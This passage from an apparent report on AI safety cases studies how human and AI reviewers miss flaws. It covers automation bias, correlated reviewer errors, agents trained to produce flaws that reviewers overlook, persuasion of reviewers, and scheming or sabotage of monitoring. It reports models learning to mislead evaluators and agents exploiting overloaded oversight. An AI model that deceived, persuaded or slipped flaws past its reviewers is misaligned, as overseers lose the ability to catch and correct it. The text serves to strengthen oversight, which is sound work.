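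Recordings of the discussions show that 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, which more careful reading would prevent. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise, which may stay unsettled until somebody does the research. In 21% of cases, people weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently. Neither person was obviously wrong in those cases, so a safety case that includes an error rate for such judgments first has to define what counts as an error.

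### Judges who have seen the AI's answer

A reviewer usually sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion, which can affect the miss rate through automation bias and confirmation bias. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested whether research helps people catch a model's mistakes. They hired 106 freelancers and gave each 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. For each question, participants gave initial odds, read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, gave new odds, researched online for about 20 minutes and gave final odds. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.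 Half of the participants also got research suggestions that the model had written to help them check its answer.

Participants with the suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without them 74%, a difference that chance could explain. Anyone who had accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%, with a miss rate of 100%.

Doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, though they moved towards wrong answers less than towards right ones. Many took finding no contrary evidence as support for the answer. One participant, who had struggled to understand a legal question, wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". GPT-4's suggestions were part of the problem. Experts thought only 39% of its suggestions for the questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

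An earlier experiment in the same paper had a similar result. Its 192 participants answered difficult questions after chatting with a weaker model, GPT-3.5. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers and were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half. The model alone scored 75%.

These results seem to conflict with a well-known 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its transcripts, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, participants who ended up with the right answer had talked to the model for an average of 4.5 turns, against 5.6 for those who ended up with the wrong one. That would make sense if people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy raises the combined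 score, but the judge catches only mistakes about things they already know, and so catches fewer as models improve.

The participants in these studies were mostly not experts, and the models are old. Expertise seems to reduce the problem but not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. According to the review, these figures should not be applied directly to practice, since the AI system was simulated.

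How often reviewers err also depends on what they are shown. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues showed fact-checkers different parts of an AI assistant's work on sentences it was unsure about. People who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse on the sentences it had got wrong than people working without help. Showing only the search results and quotations it had found raised people's accuracy from 71% to 79% where the assistant was right and didn't lower it where the assistant was wrong. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI's two most likely answers, with an explanation of each. Accuracy rose by 17 points where the AI was right, but the gain where it was wrong was too small to distinguish from chance.

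By a later round, the fact-checkers in the DeepMind study had become more practised, and their unaided accuracy had risen from 75% to 83%. The quotations no longer helped them, and showing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. A miss rate therefore applies only to the review tool and level of practice it was measured with, and a company that redesigns its tool should measure it again.

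### Judges of debates

Debate is meant to counter this deference by having a second AI system attack the answer. In earlier experiments, debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, but it didn't consistently help when they had no such advantage.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports newer experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments that few people know about. Judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Their starting accuracy was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half of them to begin with a false belief about the topic. In a comparison condition, judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy didn't improve. Even after reading a debate,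 judges were wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Asking judges how sure they are helps a little in telling right verdicts from wrong ones. In a pooled sample, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 75% of those given with at least 85% confidence. But only 28% of verdicts were given with that much confidence.

Judges' accuracy varies with the question. Human judges in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) were right 70.1% of the time after debates about disputed factual claims. A developer could not infer from either figure how often its own judges will err on the small disputed points that end a debate about AI research, especially once training has taught the debaters which points to steer towards.

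### From the test to the job

Tests of judges usually contain far more flaws than real work does, and people miss more of what they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, such as looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in scans. They note that making targets rare can by itself raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%, and that earlier studies found similar patterns in professionals and novices. The main cause seems to be that people demand more evidence before they report a target, not that they get worse at recognising one.

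The effect may differ in size for code review, which isn't visual search. But the "rare" targets in these experiments appeared in at least 1% of trials, and the coding agent's serious flaws are rarer, appearing in 0.1% of its changes. In some experiments, the effect appeared only when people were told after every answer whether they were right. Code reviewers seldom find out, which may protect them somewhat.

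Planting flaws to measure a judge's error rate changes that rate. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with feedback, many or all of which contained a T, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays. Later experiments suggest that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and helped mainly with targets that looked like the planted ones.

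If the company plants 500 flaws in a month's 10,000 changes, it raises the share of flawed changes from 0.1% to about 5%. Its reviewers will probably become more alert, so the measured miss rate will be lower than the rate in an ordinary month. If it plants only 10 a month to keep conditions realistic, it will need more than four years to reach 500. The best solution may be to plant flaws permanently at the higher rate, so that reviewers always work under the conditions in which they were measured. The measured rate then applies to real flaws that resemble the planted ones, and the company has to justify any claim about other real flaws.

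Other remedies look less promising. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, falsely told people searching mammograms that they had missed cancers. The participants then missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms. Signing a pledge reduced misses in a search for letters but not in a search for cancers, so a fix that works on a simple laboratory task may fail on a harder one.

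Reviewers' attention also drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* hypothesizes that people disengage more often when there is rarely anything to find. If so, telling reviewers to be stricter won't help much, but shorter shifts might.

People also check less when they are busy or think little is at stake. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents described approving actions without thinking about what they contained. "When I am rushing, I am more mindless," one said. A test that gives everyone a quiet room and 20 minutes per change won't measure this effect. UK AISI adds that people auditing the work of AI research agents may often not know the code they are reading, while trial participants may have had time to learn it.

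Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably try harder, as the factory inspectors in Swain and Guttmann's handbook did. Hiding planted flaws among real work helps only while reviewers can't tell the planted flaws from real ones. If an AI model writes all the planted flaws and tends to put them in similar places, reviewers may learn the pattern, which will raise their scores without helping them catch more real flaws. The company can check for this by mixing planted flaws with real ones from past incidents and asking people which are which.

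It can also record, for each planted flaw, the length of the queue, how late in the shift it was and how many minutes the reviewer spent. If misses are twice as common on the busiest days, the miss rate for those days belongs in the safety case, because an agent trying to get a flaw past the reviewer would submit it then.

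## When the judge's errors are selected for or shared by several reviewers

Suppose the company in the code-review example has correctly measured its reviewer's miss rate as 20%. That average can hide large differences between kinds of flaw. Say that 80% of the agent's serious flaws are easy to spot, and the reviewer misses 5% of them. The other 20% are hard, and the reviewer misses 80% of those. The average is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 80% = 20%. This figure becomes a bad guide if training changes the mix of flaws, or if the company adds a second reviewer who struggles with the same hard flaws.

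### Training against the judge

When an agent learns from the reviewer's verdicts, training penalises nearly all of its easy-to-spot flaws and rewards most of its hard-to-spot ones. In the extreme case, only hard-to-spot flaws remain, and the reviewer's miss rate rises to 80%.

The harm this does depends on what happens to the easy flaws. The table assumes the agent used to submit 10 flaws a month.

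| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Caught | Accepted | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8 | 2 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 20% |
| Training removes the easy flaws | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 80% |
| Training replaces them with hard ones | 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 80% |

If training removes the easy flaws, the product gets slightly safer. If training replaces them with harder ones, four times as many flaws get into the product. In both cases the reviewer catches far fewer flaws than before, so the company will probably conclude that the agent has improved.

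In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) observed something close to the bottom row. They trained a small coding model on a reward that imitated their human evaluators, who mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests. Training barely changed how often the programs were correct. But on problems the model got wrong both before and after training, the evaluators' miss rate rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for. The evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs, so they hadn't become lazier. The researchers hadn't tried to make the model deceptive, and when they rewarded actual correctness instead, it misled people far less. The study used only ten students as programming evaluators and the model is old, but the mechanism doesn't depend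 on either.

Errors that a model can't learn to trigger do much less damage. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use in training, and concludes that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. In one study, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40% of maths questions still reached 72% accuracy, against 76% with correct rewards. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports that accuracy fell to 0.6% when a checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, compared with 86% under a correct checker. When the word worked only half the time, the model stopped exploiting it. A company may therefore be able to stop a model from learning to use a blind spot without eliminating it, though nobody has shown that people's blind spots work the same way.

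A judge's miss rate can also rise when no model has been trained on its verdicts. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's review accepted 32% of the wrong answers from a weak model and 83% of those from a strong one.

### Two reviewers and the same hard flaws

Suppose the company adds a second reviewer with the same strengths and weaknesses, who works in a separate room and never talks to the first. Both reviewers miss 0.25% of the easy flaws (5% × 5%) and 64% of the hard ones (80% × 80%), which comes to 13% of all flaws. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 4% (20% × 20%).

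The two reviewers don't influence each other. But if the first missed a flaw, it is probably a hard one, so the second has a 65% chance of missing it too. That is above the 60% that THERP's formula gives for high dependence. Hiding the first reviewer's verdict doesn't reduce the dependence that comes from some flaws being harder to spot.

Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s. Some assumed that if several teams wrote the same program separately, the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such versions through a million tests each and found that they failed together substantially more often than independence would predict (recounted in Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Eckhardt and Lee had already modeled one explanation in 1985: some inputs are harder for everyone. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion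 software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended their model to teams that use different methods. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) then applied it to people looking for faults, which is the reviewer's job.

In the model, a(i) is the chance that reviewer A misses flaw i, and b(i) is the same for reviewer B. On any single flaw, the two miss independently. Averaged over all flaws, the result is

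P(both miss) = mean(a) × mean(b) + Cov(a, b)

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive if the flaws that are hard for A tend to be hard for B. For two reviewers who are alike, it equals the variance in difficulty, which is 0.09 in the example and explains the increase from 4% to 13%. That variance is zero only if every flaw is equally hard, so treating such reviewers as independent is almost always too optimistic.

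| Similar reviewers | Flaws all of them miss, if independent | Flaws all of them miss in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 3.4% |

It takes eight of these reviewers to achieve what independence promises from two.

The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the second reviewer runs the code instead of reading it, and misses only 5% of the flaws that are hard to see by reading but just under 24% of the others. The second reviewer still misses 20% of flaws overall, but only about 1.8% of flaws get past both reviewers.

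Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with an experiment in which students looked for planted faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. The analysis covered 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested it. From the share of students who missed each fault, the researchers calculated what different pairs would miss. In one program, two readers would miss 25.3% of the faults, compared with 19.4% if their misses were independent. A reader and a tester would miss 17.9%, compared with 21.7% under independence. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. In the other program, a mixed pair would do slightly worse than under independence but still better than two readers. Each program had only eight faults, so these figures can't show how often the methods would complement each other as well as they did in the first program. But Littlewood and colleagues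 also prove that, in general, if two rounds of one method are as good as two rounds of another, one round of each is better than two rounds of either.

Training against the judge makes the choice of second reviewer even more important. If only the flaws that are hard to see by reading remain, 64% of them get past two similar readers, while 4% get past both the reader and the tester. If the agent also learns from the tester's verdicts, it will drift towards flaws that both miss. The 4% figure then holds only if there is no third kind of flaw that neither can find.

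### AI agents that do safety research

Errors that are selected for and errors that reviewers share both arise in the plan to automate AI safety research. Bowkis and colleagues consider a chain of AI agents in which each generation helps produce the safety assessment for the next. They expect the agents' errors to be harder to find than those in human research, even if no agent sabotages the work.

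Training on human feedback optimises agents to produce research that looks right to people, so the errors that remain are mostly ones that reviewers overlook. Some mistakes will also be unfamiliar. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is being tested, which a human researcher is unlikely to do. Agents can also produce so many papers that reviewers have to hurry. Eventually, a safety argument may rely on concepts that people can't follow, and reviewers could then only guess whether it is sound.

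Copies of one model share weights and training data, so their errors are likely to be correlated. There is good evidence for this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap more when the models come from the same developer and when they are individually more accurate. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, nine leading AI judges were equivalent to about two independent votes. The overlap varies, though. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), six AI review systems looked for errors planted in astrophysics papers, and the correlations between their detections ranged from 0.2 to 0.54.

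One objection is that human science is also full of shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. Bowkis and colleagues reply that science recovers from such errors because later experiments expose them, as the Michelson–Morley experiment did in 1887. An overly optimistic safety assessment, however, could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. The reply is strongest for systems more capable than people. With weaker models, researchers can still test their methods and discover failures without much harm, but they don't know whether the same methods will work on more capable ones.

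### Combining correlated evidence

Even if every research paper is sound, people can make mistakes when they combine the evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own). All ten rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the odds that the agent is scheming start at even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the probability of scheming to about 0.1%. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the theory they all rely on is wrong, in which case the papers provide no evidence and the probability stays at 50%. The overall probability is then about 5%, roughly 50 times higher. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely lower it.

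To combine the papers correctly, someone has to judge how their possible errors are linked, with little evidence to go on. Some links are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique. Others don't show up when papers are compared two at a time. For example, when two coins are tossed, the result of the first, the result of the second, and whether they match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third. The links can also change suddenly. If the new agent learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that relies on it being unable to do so fails at once. The people judging the links may also share the assumption that links the papers, and have no safe way to find out that they were wrong.

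Reviewers can also agree on a wrong answer. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) describes four AI systems that searched company filings for limits set by lenders. When all four reported a limit, they were nearly always right. But all four missed the limit in an estimated one in eight of the filings that contained one. The reference answers came from other AI models, so the study couldn't detect any errors those models shared with the four systems.

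Human reviewers may bring more variety than AI models. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared how AI models and experts appraised the same biology papers. The models tended to name similar limitations, while the experts named different, complementary ones.

Reading fewer papers would make the links easier to track, but if an agent picks the papers, people have to trust its choice. Debate doesn't yet solve the problem, because it breaks a claim into parts that combine logically, while a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new results that people can check. These results would be scored by how well another agent can predict the original findings from them, though nobody has shown that the approach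 works.

### Pairing people with AI

Mistakes unfamiliar to people are a problem when an AI system does the work and a person checks it, but they can be an advantage when both check the same work, because each may catch what the other misses.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) makes this case in response to a test of laboratory safety. The test's creators had concluded that AI models were unsafe to use in laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour argues that the important figure is how often the researcher and the AI miss the same hazard. If a researcher misses 20% of hazards and the AI misses 30%, Radpour calculates that both will miss 6%, rising to 15% if the researcher is tired and misses 50%. The AI doesn't get tired or grow used to bad practice, so its lapses should come at different times from the researcher's.

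It is right to judge the researcher and the AI as a pair, but the 6% joint miss rate comes from multiplying the researcher's 20% by the AI's 30%, which assumes their misses are independent. Those two rates alone allow any joint rate from 0% to 20%, and at 20% the AI catches nothing that the researcher misses. Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, but expects them to stay largely uncorrelated when the AI only advises. That expectation doesn't account for hazards that are hard for both to detect.

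Mammography provides some of the best measurements of this overlap. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, ran an AI system on the mammograms of 454 women with cancer and compared its results with the radiologists' original readings:

| | Radiologist found the cancer | Radiologist missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI found it | 205 | 66 |
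| AI missed it | 38 | 145 |

The radiologists missed 46% of the cancers and the AI missed 40%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed about 19% of the cancers, but they both missed 32%. The AI found 60% of all the cancers but only 31% of those the radiologists had missed. Some cancers may not have been visible on the mammogram, which would increase the overlap. Similarly, code can have flaws that nobody could detect from the code alone.

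If errors overlapped in Radpour's example as they did here, the joint miss rate would be about 10% or 16%. The first figure carries over the ratio of the joint miss rate to the rate expected if errors were independent, and the second carries over the correlation between errors. The AI would still help, but less than Radpour's figure suggests.

A much larger study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested Google's system on mammograms from 115,973 women in Britain. The system flagged 91% of the cancers found at that screening but only 25% of those found between then and the next one, some of which may not yet have been visible. In a simulation, replacing the second of two human readers with the AI caught 231 cancers that the two people had missed and missed 40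 that they had found. So the AI was a useful second reader even though its errors were far from independent of people's.

AI systems seem to differ more from people than from one another. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people and four AI models tried to spot fake images made to look like legal evidence. Correct answers correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between any two models, but at only 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. The types of error can differ too. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges of clinical notes were especially bad at noticing omissions. In a separate study of a different task, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

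### Reviewers who see each other's answers

These comparisons mostly concern people and AI systems working apart. When they work together, automation bias can create new shared errors. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a radiologist who sees marks that a computer aid has placed on a mammogram. Their figures are invented but realistic:

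| Cancers | Share of all cancers | Aid misses | Reader misses if the aid marks the cancer | Reader misses if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Overall, the reader misses 18.9% of the cancers. Making the aid ten times less likely to miss the easy ones only reduces this to 18.7%, because the reader usually finds those anyway. The same improvement on the difficult ones reduces it to 17.1%. Even a perfect aid would leave it at 16.6% unless the reader's behaviour also changed. A company choosing an AI assistant for its code reviewers should therefore check how well it detects the flaws those reviewers miss, which its average accuracy doesn't measure.

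An AI system can also copy the person. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a trial in which a model answered either before or after the doctor. When it answered second, it gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. An AI reviewer that reads the human's comments before forming its own view may add little to them.

### Evidence for partial independence

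A safety case can often avoid claiming that the reviewers' errors are independent. The company can plant flaws, have the person and the AI review them separately, and count how many both miss. If 65 of 500 planted flaws are missed by both, the joint miss rate is 13%, with a 95% upper bound of about 16%. That bound holds for flaws like the planted ones, whatever caused the reviewers' errors to overlap.

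Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modeling software design diversity*, warn that the actual dependence between failures is hard to assess. People may be tempted to claim independence when the joint miss rate is too low to measure directly. An audit that Amoei and colleagues propose for hospitals shows how much evidence is needed to assess dependence. The hospital records each doctor's diagnosis before the doctor sees the AI's answer, runs a fixed version of the AI on the same cases, and compares both with a reference diagnosis. In their example of 1,000 cases, the doctor is wrong in 9.5% and the AI in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases, but the audit finds 1.5%, about twice as many.

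One suggestion is to reject the AI if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the rate expected if errors were independent, and to collect more cases if the result is too uncertain to tell. Even a pair whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because about seven shared errors are too few to establish a rate. With 20,000 cases, it would pass 60% of the time. The hospital also has to repeat the audit with doctors using the AI, and again whenever the AI changes.

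With less data, a company can still calculate a cautious upper limit on how often two reviewers miss the same flaw. *Impact of difficulty variation on coincident failure probability* derives such a limit for a system with two safety channels, using the average failure rate of one and the known variation in difficulty for the other. In code review, suppose the company knows the reviewer's miss rates on easy and hard flaws, but only that an AI checker misses 10% overall. In the worst case, all of the AI's misses are hard flaws. Hard flaws make up 20% of the total, so the AI misses half of them. The reviewer misses 80% of hard flaws, so both miss 0.2 × 50% × 80% = 8% of all flaws, compared with 2% under independence. The company can claim the 8% limit without knowing which flaws the AI misses, provided that the two work separately and share no further weaknesses within each group.

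These figures all assume that the mix of flaws stays the same, but training can change it. One way to detect a change is to keep a second, different reviewer's verdicts out of training. Suppose the second reviewer is the tester from the earlier example, and training replaces the agent's easy flaws with hard ones. The first reviewer's catches fall from 8 a month to 2, which looks like progress, but the tester's catches rise from 8 to 9.5.

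## Finding and resolving doubts about the judge

If the tester starts catching more flaws while the first reviewer catches fewer, the company has a reason to doubt its premise that reviewers accept at most 20% of serious flaws. Such a reason is called a defeater, and someone has to address it before anyone can rely on the premise. One defeater, that the judge makes mistakes, needs special treatment because everyone already knows it is true.

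### From a doubt to a decision

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a procedure for handling doubts in a safety case. Suppose an engineer suspects that reviewers don't read long changes properly. The engineer adds this doubt to the safety case diagram and points it at the premise about the judge. The premise then counts as unsupported, even though nobody has yet shown that anything is wrong.

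The engineer next makes the doubt specific enough to investigate: "Reviewers approve most changes of over 1,000 lines in less than five minutes." Logs from the review tool seem to confirm this. But a colleague objects that the tool only times the approval screen, and that reviewers read the code in another program. This objection is itself a defeater of the first defeater. If the colleague is right, the logs don't measure how long reviewers spend on a change, and the engineer needs better data.

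If the evidence refutes the engineer's defeater, the premise regains whatever support it had before. If the evidence confirms the defeater, the company has to change the argument, the system or both. For example, it could make the agent split long changes into short ones and then run a new trial. Engineers can then mark the defeater as addressed and keep it as a note for anyone who later has the same doubt. If the evidence is inconclusive, the defeater stays open and the safety case is unfinished, unless the company justifies accepting the doubt as minor.

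Most defeaters are exploratory, meaning they cast doubt on a claim without contradicting it. For example, "Reviewers skim long changes" casts doubt on the claim that reviewers accept at most 20% of serious flaws, but the two could both be true if most of the agent's flaws are in short changes. An exact defeater is the negation of the claim, such as "Reviewers accept more than 20% of serious flaws."

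| Result of the investigation | Effect of an exploratory defeater | Effect of an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Sustained | The claim is unsupported. | The claim is false. |
| Refuted | The claim keeps the support it had. | The claim is true. |
| Still open | The claim is unsupported. | The claim is unsupported. |

A false claim leaves the claims above it unsupported, but it doesn't make them false. Someone who concludes that the product must contain flaws because reviewers sometimes miss them commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent, which is reasoning from "if A, then B" to "if not A, then not B".

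Doubt can also spread downwards. If the company has defined "serious flaw" badly near the top of the argument, all the evidence below may support the wrong claim. Bloomfield and colleagues' software tracks only doubt that spreads upwards, because they think people must judge which lower parts need rework.

### Claims, evidence and inferences

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a new trial in which reviewers accept 150 of 500 planted flaws. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for instance because the reviewers in the trial could tell which flaws were planted. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference. The trial may have been sound, but if it used only Python code and the agent now writes in C, the result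 may not carry over. (Bloomfield and Rushby use "undercutting" for both of the last two.)

The distinction helps the company choose a repair. If a rebutting defeater is sustained, the company has to change the claim or the system. It can answer an undermining defeater with better evidence, and an undercutting one by narrowing the claim or showing that the result does carry over.

Evidence can also be accurate but too weak to matter. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. For example, an expert panel might recheck 500 of the month's roughly 10,000 accepted changes. The panel would have about a 90% chance of finding no serious flaws if the reviewers had accepted 2 of the agent's 10 flawed changes, and about a 60% chance if they had accepted all 10. A clean recheck is only 1.5 times as likely when the reviewers caught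 eight of the flaws as when they caught none. By contrast, reviewers who miss half of all flaws would almost never catch 400 out of 500 planted ones, so that result would be strong evidence against a miss rate of 50%.

### When the defeater is true

The original judge premise in the code-review example was "The reviewer rejects every seriously flawed change." Its exact defeater is "The reviewer accepts at least one seriously flawed change." In the trial with planted flaws, reviewers accepted 100 of the 500 flawed changes, so nobody can refute this defeater and the premise is false. The top-level claim is therefore unsupported, however good the rest of the argument is.

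Bloomfield and colleagues allow a defeater to be accepted as a known limitation only when the risk is insignificant. Missing one serious flaw in five is a significant risk, so this defeater can't be accepted on the grounds that all people make mistakes. Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, an accepted defeater counts as false for the purposes of the argument. If this one were accepted, the premise that the reviewer rejects every flawed change would count as true, and the safety case could appear complete.

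The company therefore has to rewrite the argument so that it no longer needs a perfect judge:

| Part of the argument | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Top-level claim | The agent puts no serious flaw into the product. | Flaws from the agent cause no unacceptable harm. |
| Judge premise | The reviewer rejects every seriously flawed change. | Under the stated conditions, reviewers accept at most 20% of seriously flawed changes. |
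| Claim about the agent | None | The agent submits an average of at most 10 seriously flawed changes a month. |
| Claim about the consequences | None | An average of two serious flaws a month causes no unacceptable harm, because the company can find and undo the damage. |

A single missed flaw no longer contradicts the judge premise. The exact defeater is now "Reviewers accept more than 20%", which evidence can settle. If reviewers miss 100 of 500 planted flaws, exactly 20%, the defeater remains unresolved, but a trial with fewer misses could refute it.

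Much of the doubt now concerns the claim about consequences. If one flaw could expose every customer's data, that claim is false, and the company has to change the system because rewording the judge premise won't fix the argument. It could bar the agent from code that handles customer data, or add the tester whose weaknesses differ from the reviewer's, which would reduce accepted flaws from two a month to about two a year.

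The claims about the reviewers and the agent can also fail together, because the company's estimate of 10 flaws a month depends on the miss rate. If the true rate is 50%, the agent submits 16 flaws and 8 of them get through, four times as many as the safety case allows for. A defeater for the miss rate should therefore also point to the claim about the agent.

### Eight doubts about the code reviewers

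Rewriting the premise makes room for doubts that the company can investigate. This table applies the method to the rewritten argument, including the version with a second reviewer:

| Defeater | What it attacks | Evidence that would help settle it | Change if sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload: reviewers don't get 20 minutes per change. | The claim that the stated conditions hold | Reading times and queue lengths, including on the busiest days | Limit the agent's submissions, hire reviewers or measure the miss rate at the real pace. |
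| Persuasion: the agent's explanations talk reviewers into accepting flaws. | The trial, if its flaws came without explanations | A trial in which the agent defends half of the planted flaws | Hide the explanation until the reviewer has given a first verdict. |
| Unfamiliar questions: the agent writes kinds of code that the trial didn't cover. | The inference from the trial to current work | A comparison of languages, lengths and parts of the product | Restrict the agent to tested kinds of code or send the rest to specialists. |
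| Shared blind spots: both reviewers miss the same flaws. | The inference that a second reviewer catches most of what the first misses | A count of the planted flaws that both miss | Use the measured joint rate or replace one reader with a tester. |
| Test conditions unlike use: reviewers tried harder because they knew about the trial. | The trial | Scores on flaws hidden in the ordinary queue | Use the ordinary scores and keep planting flaws. |
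| Adaptation: training has taught the agent to write flaws that reviewers miss. | The inference from an older agent to the current one | A new trial with flaws from the latest version, and the catches of a reviewer whose verdicts stay out of training | Measure again after each update or stop training on the verdicts. |
| Undercounting: the agent submits more flaws than the company thinks. | The claim about the agent | Separate searches by a tester, and flaws that surface later | Raise the estimate and recalculate the number accepted. |
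| Combination: changes that are harmless alone do harm together. | The inference from single changes to the whole product | Tests of the assembled product with flaws split across changes | Add a review of each release. |

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests prioritizing defeaters by their effect on the top-level claim, how likely they are to be sustained and how much work they take to resolve. Reviewer overload would probably come first here, because the company already has much of the data needed to check for it, and if reviewers are rushing, the measured miss rate doesn't apply to their work.

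The doubt about persuasion is harder to settle because a trial shows only how persuasive the agent was at the time. The agent may have held back, or it may improve later. For defeaters like this one, the company should record what would reopen the question, such as a new version of the agent or a redesigned review tool.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

In April 2026, six outside reviewers published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which describes their search for defeaters in Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each spent about one day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. To avoid groupthink, they first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts. They then modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm, weighed the evidence and built arguments against the case. Two of them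 checked the logic node by node, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team listed 20 defeaters, half of which DeepMind had already noted.

The reviewers found an intuitive analogy but no substantive evidence for DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight prevents humans from causing severe harm. They pointed out that the analogy works only if ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, and if AI agents get at least as much oversight as employees and resemble humans in the ways that matter to an overseer.

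Neither the CrowdStrike outage nor the Knight Capital losses required stealth, so both are rebutting defeaters for the first of these assumptions. DeepMind had raised doubts about the other two, noting that companies might oversee AI less strictly to save money, and that AI agents can act faster than people and may have more opportunities to do harm. It still expected the safety case to hold in the near future, but the reviewers found no assessment of the remaining risks and no explanation of why they were acceptable.

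The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments for an opposing conclusion. One concludes that DeepMind's reliance on human oversight is unjustified, for five reasons:

- DeepMind doesn't specify who reviews what, how quickly they can intervene or how they would shut the model down.
- Severe harm has occurred under ordinary oversight before.
- AI agents can produce more work than people can review, and many copies of one model can fail in the same way.
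- Commercial pressure and growing trust in AI will probably weaken oversight.
- Reviewers are prone to automation bias, alert fatigue, time pressure and manipulation.

For the last point, they cite DeepMind's own tests, in which models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without being detected. They add that AI systems may help write the software that later monitors AI, which would make that oversight open to sabotage.

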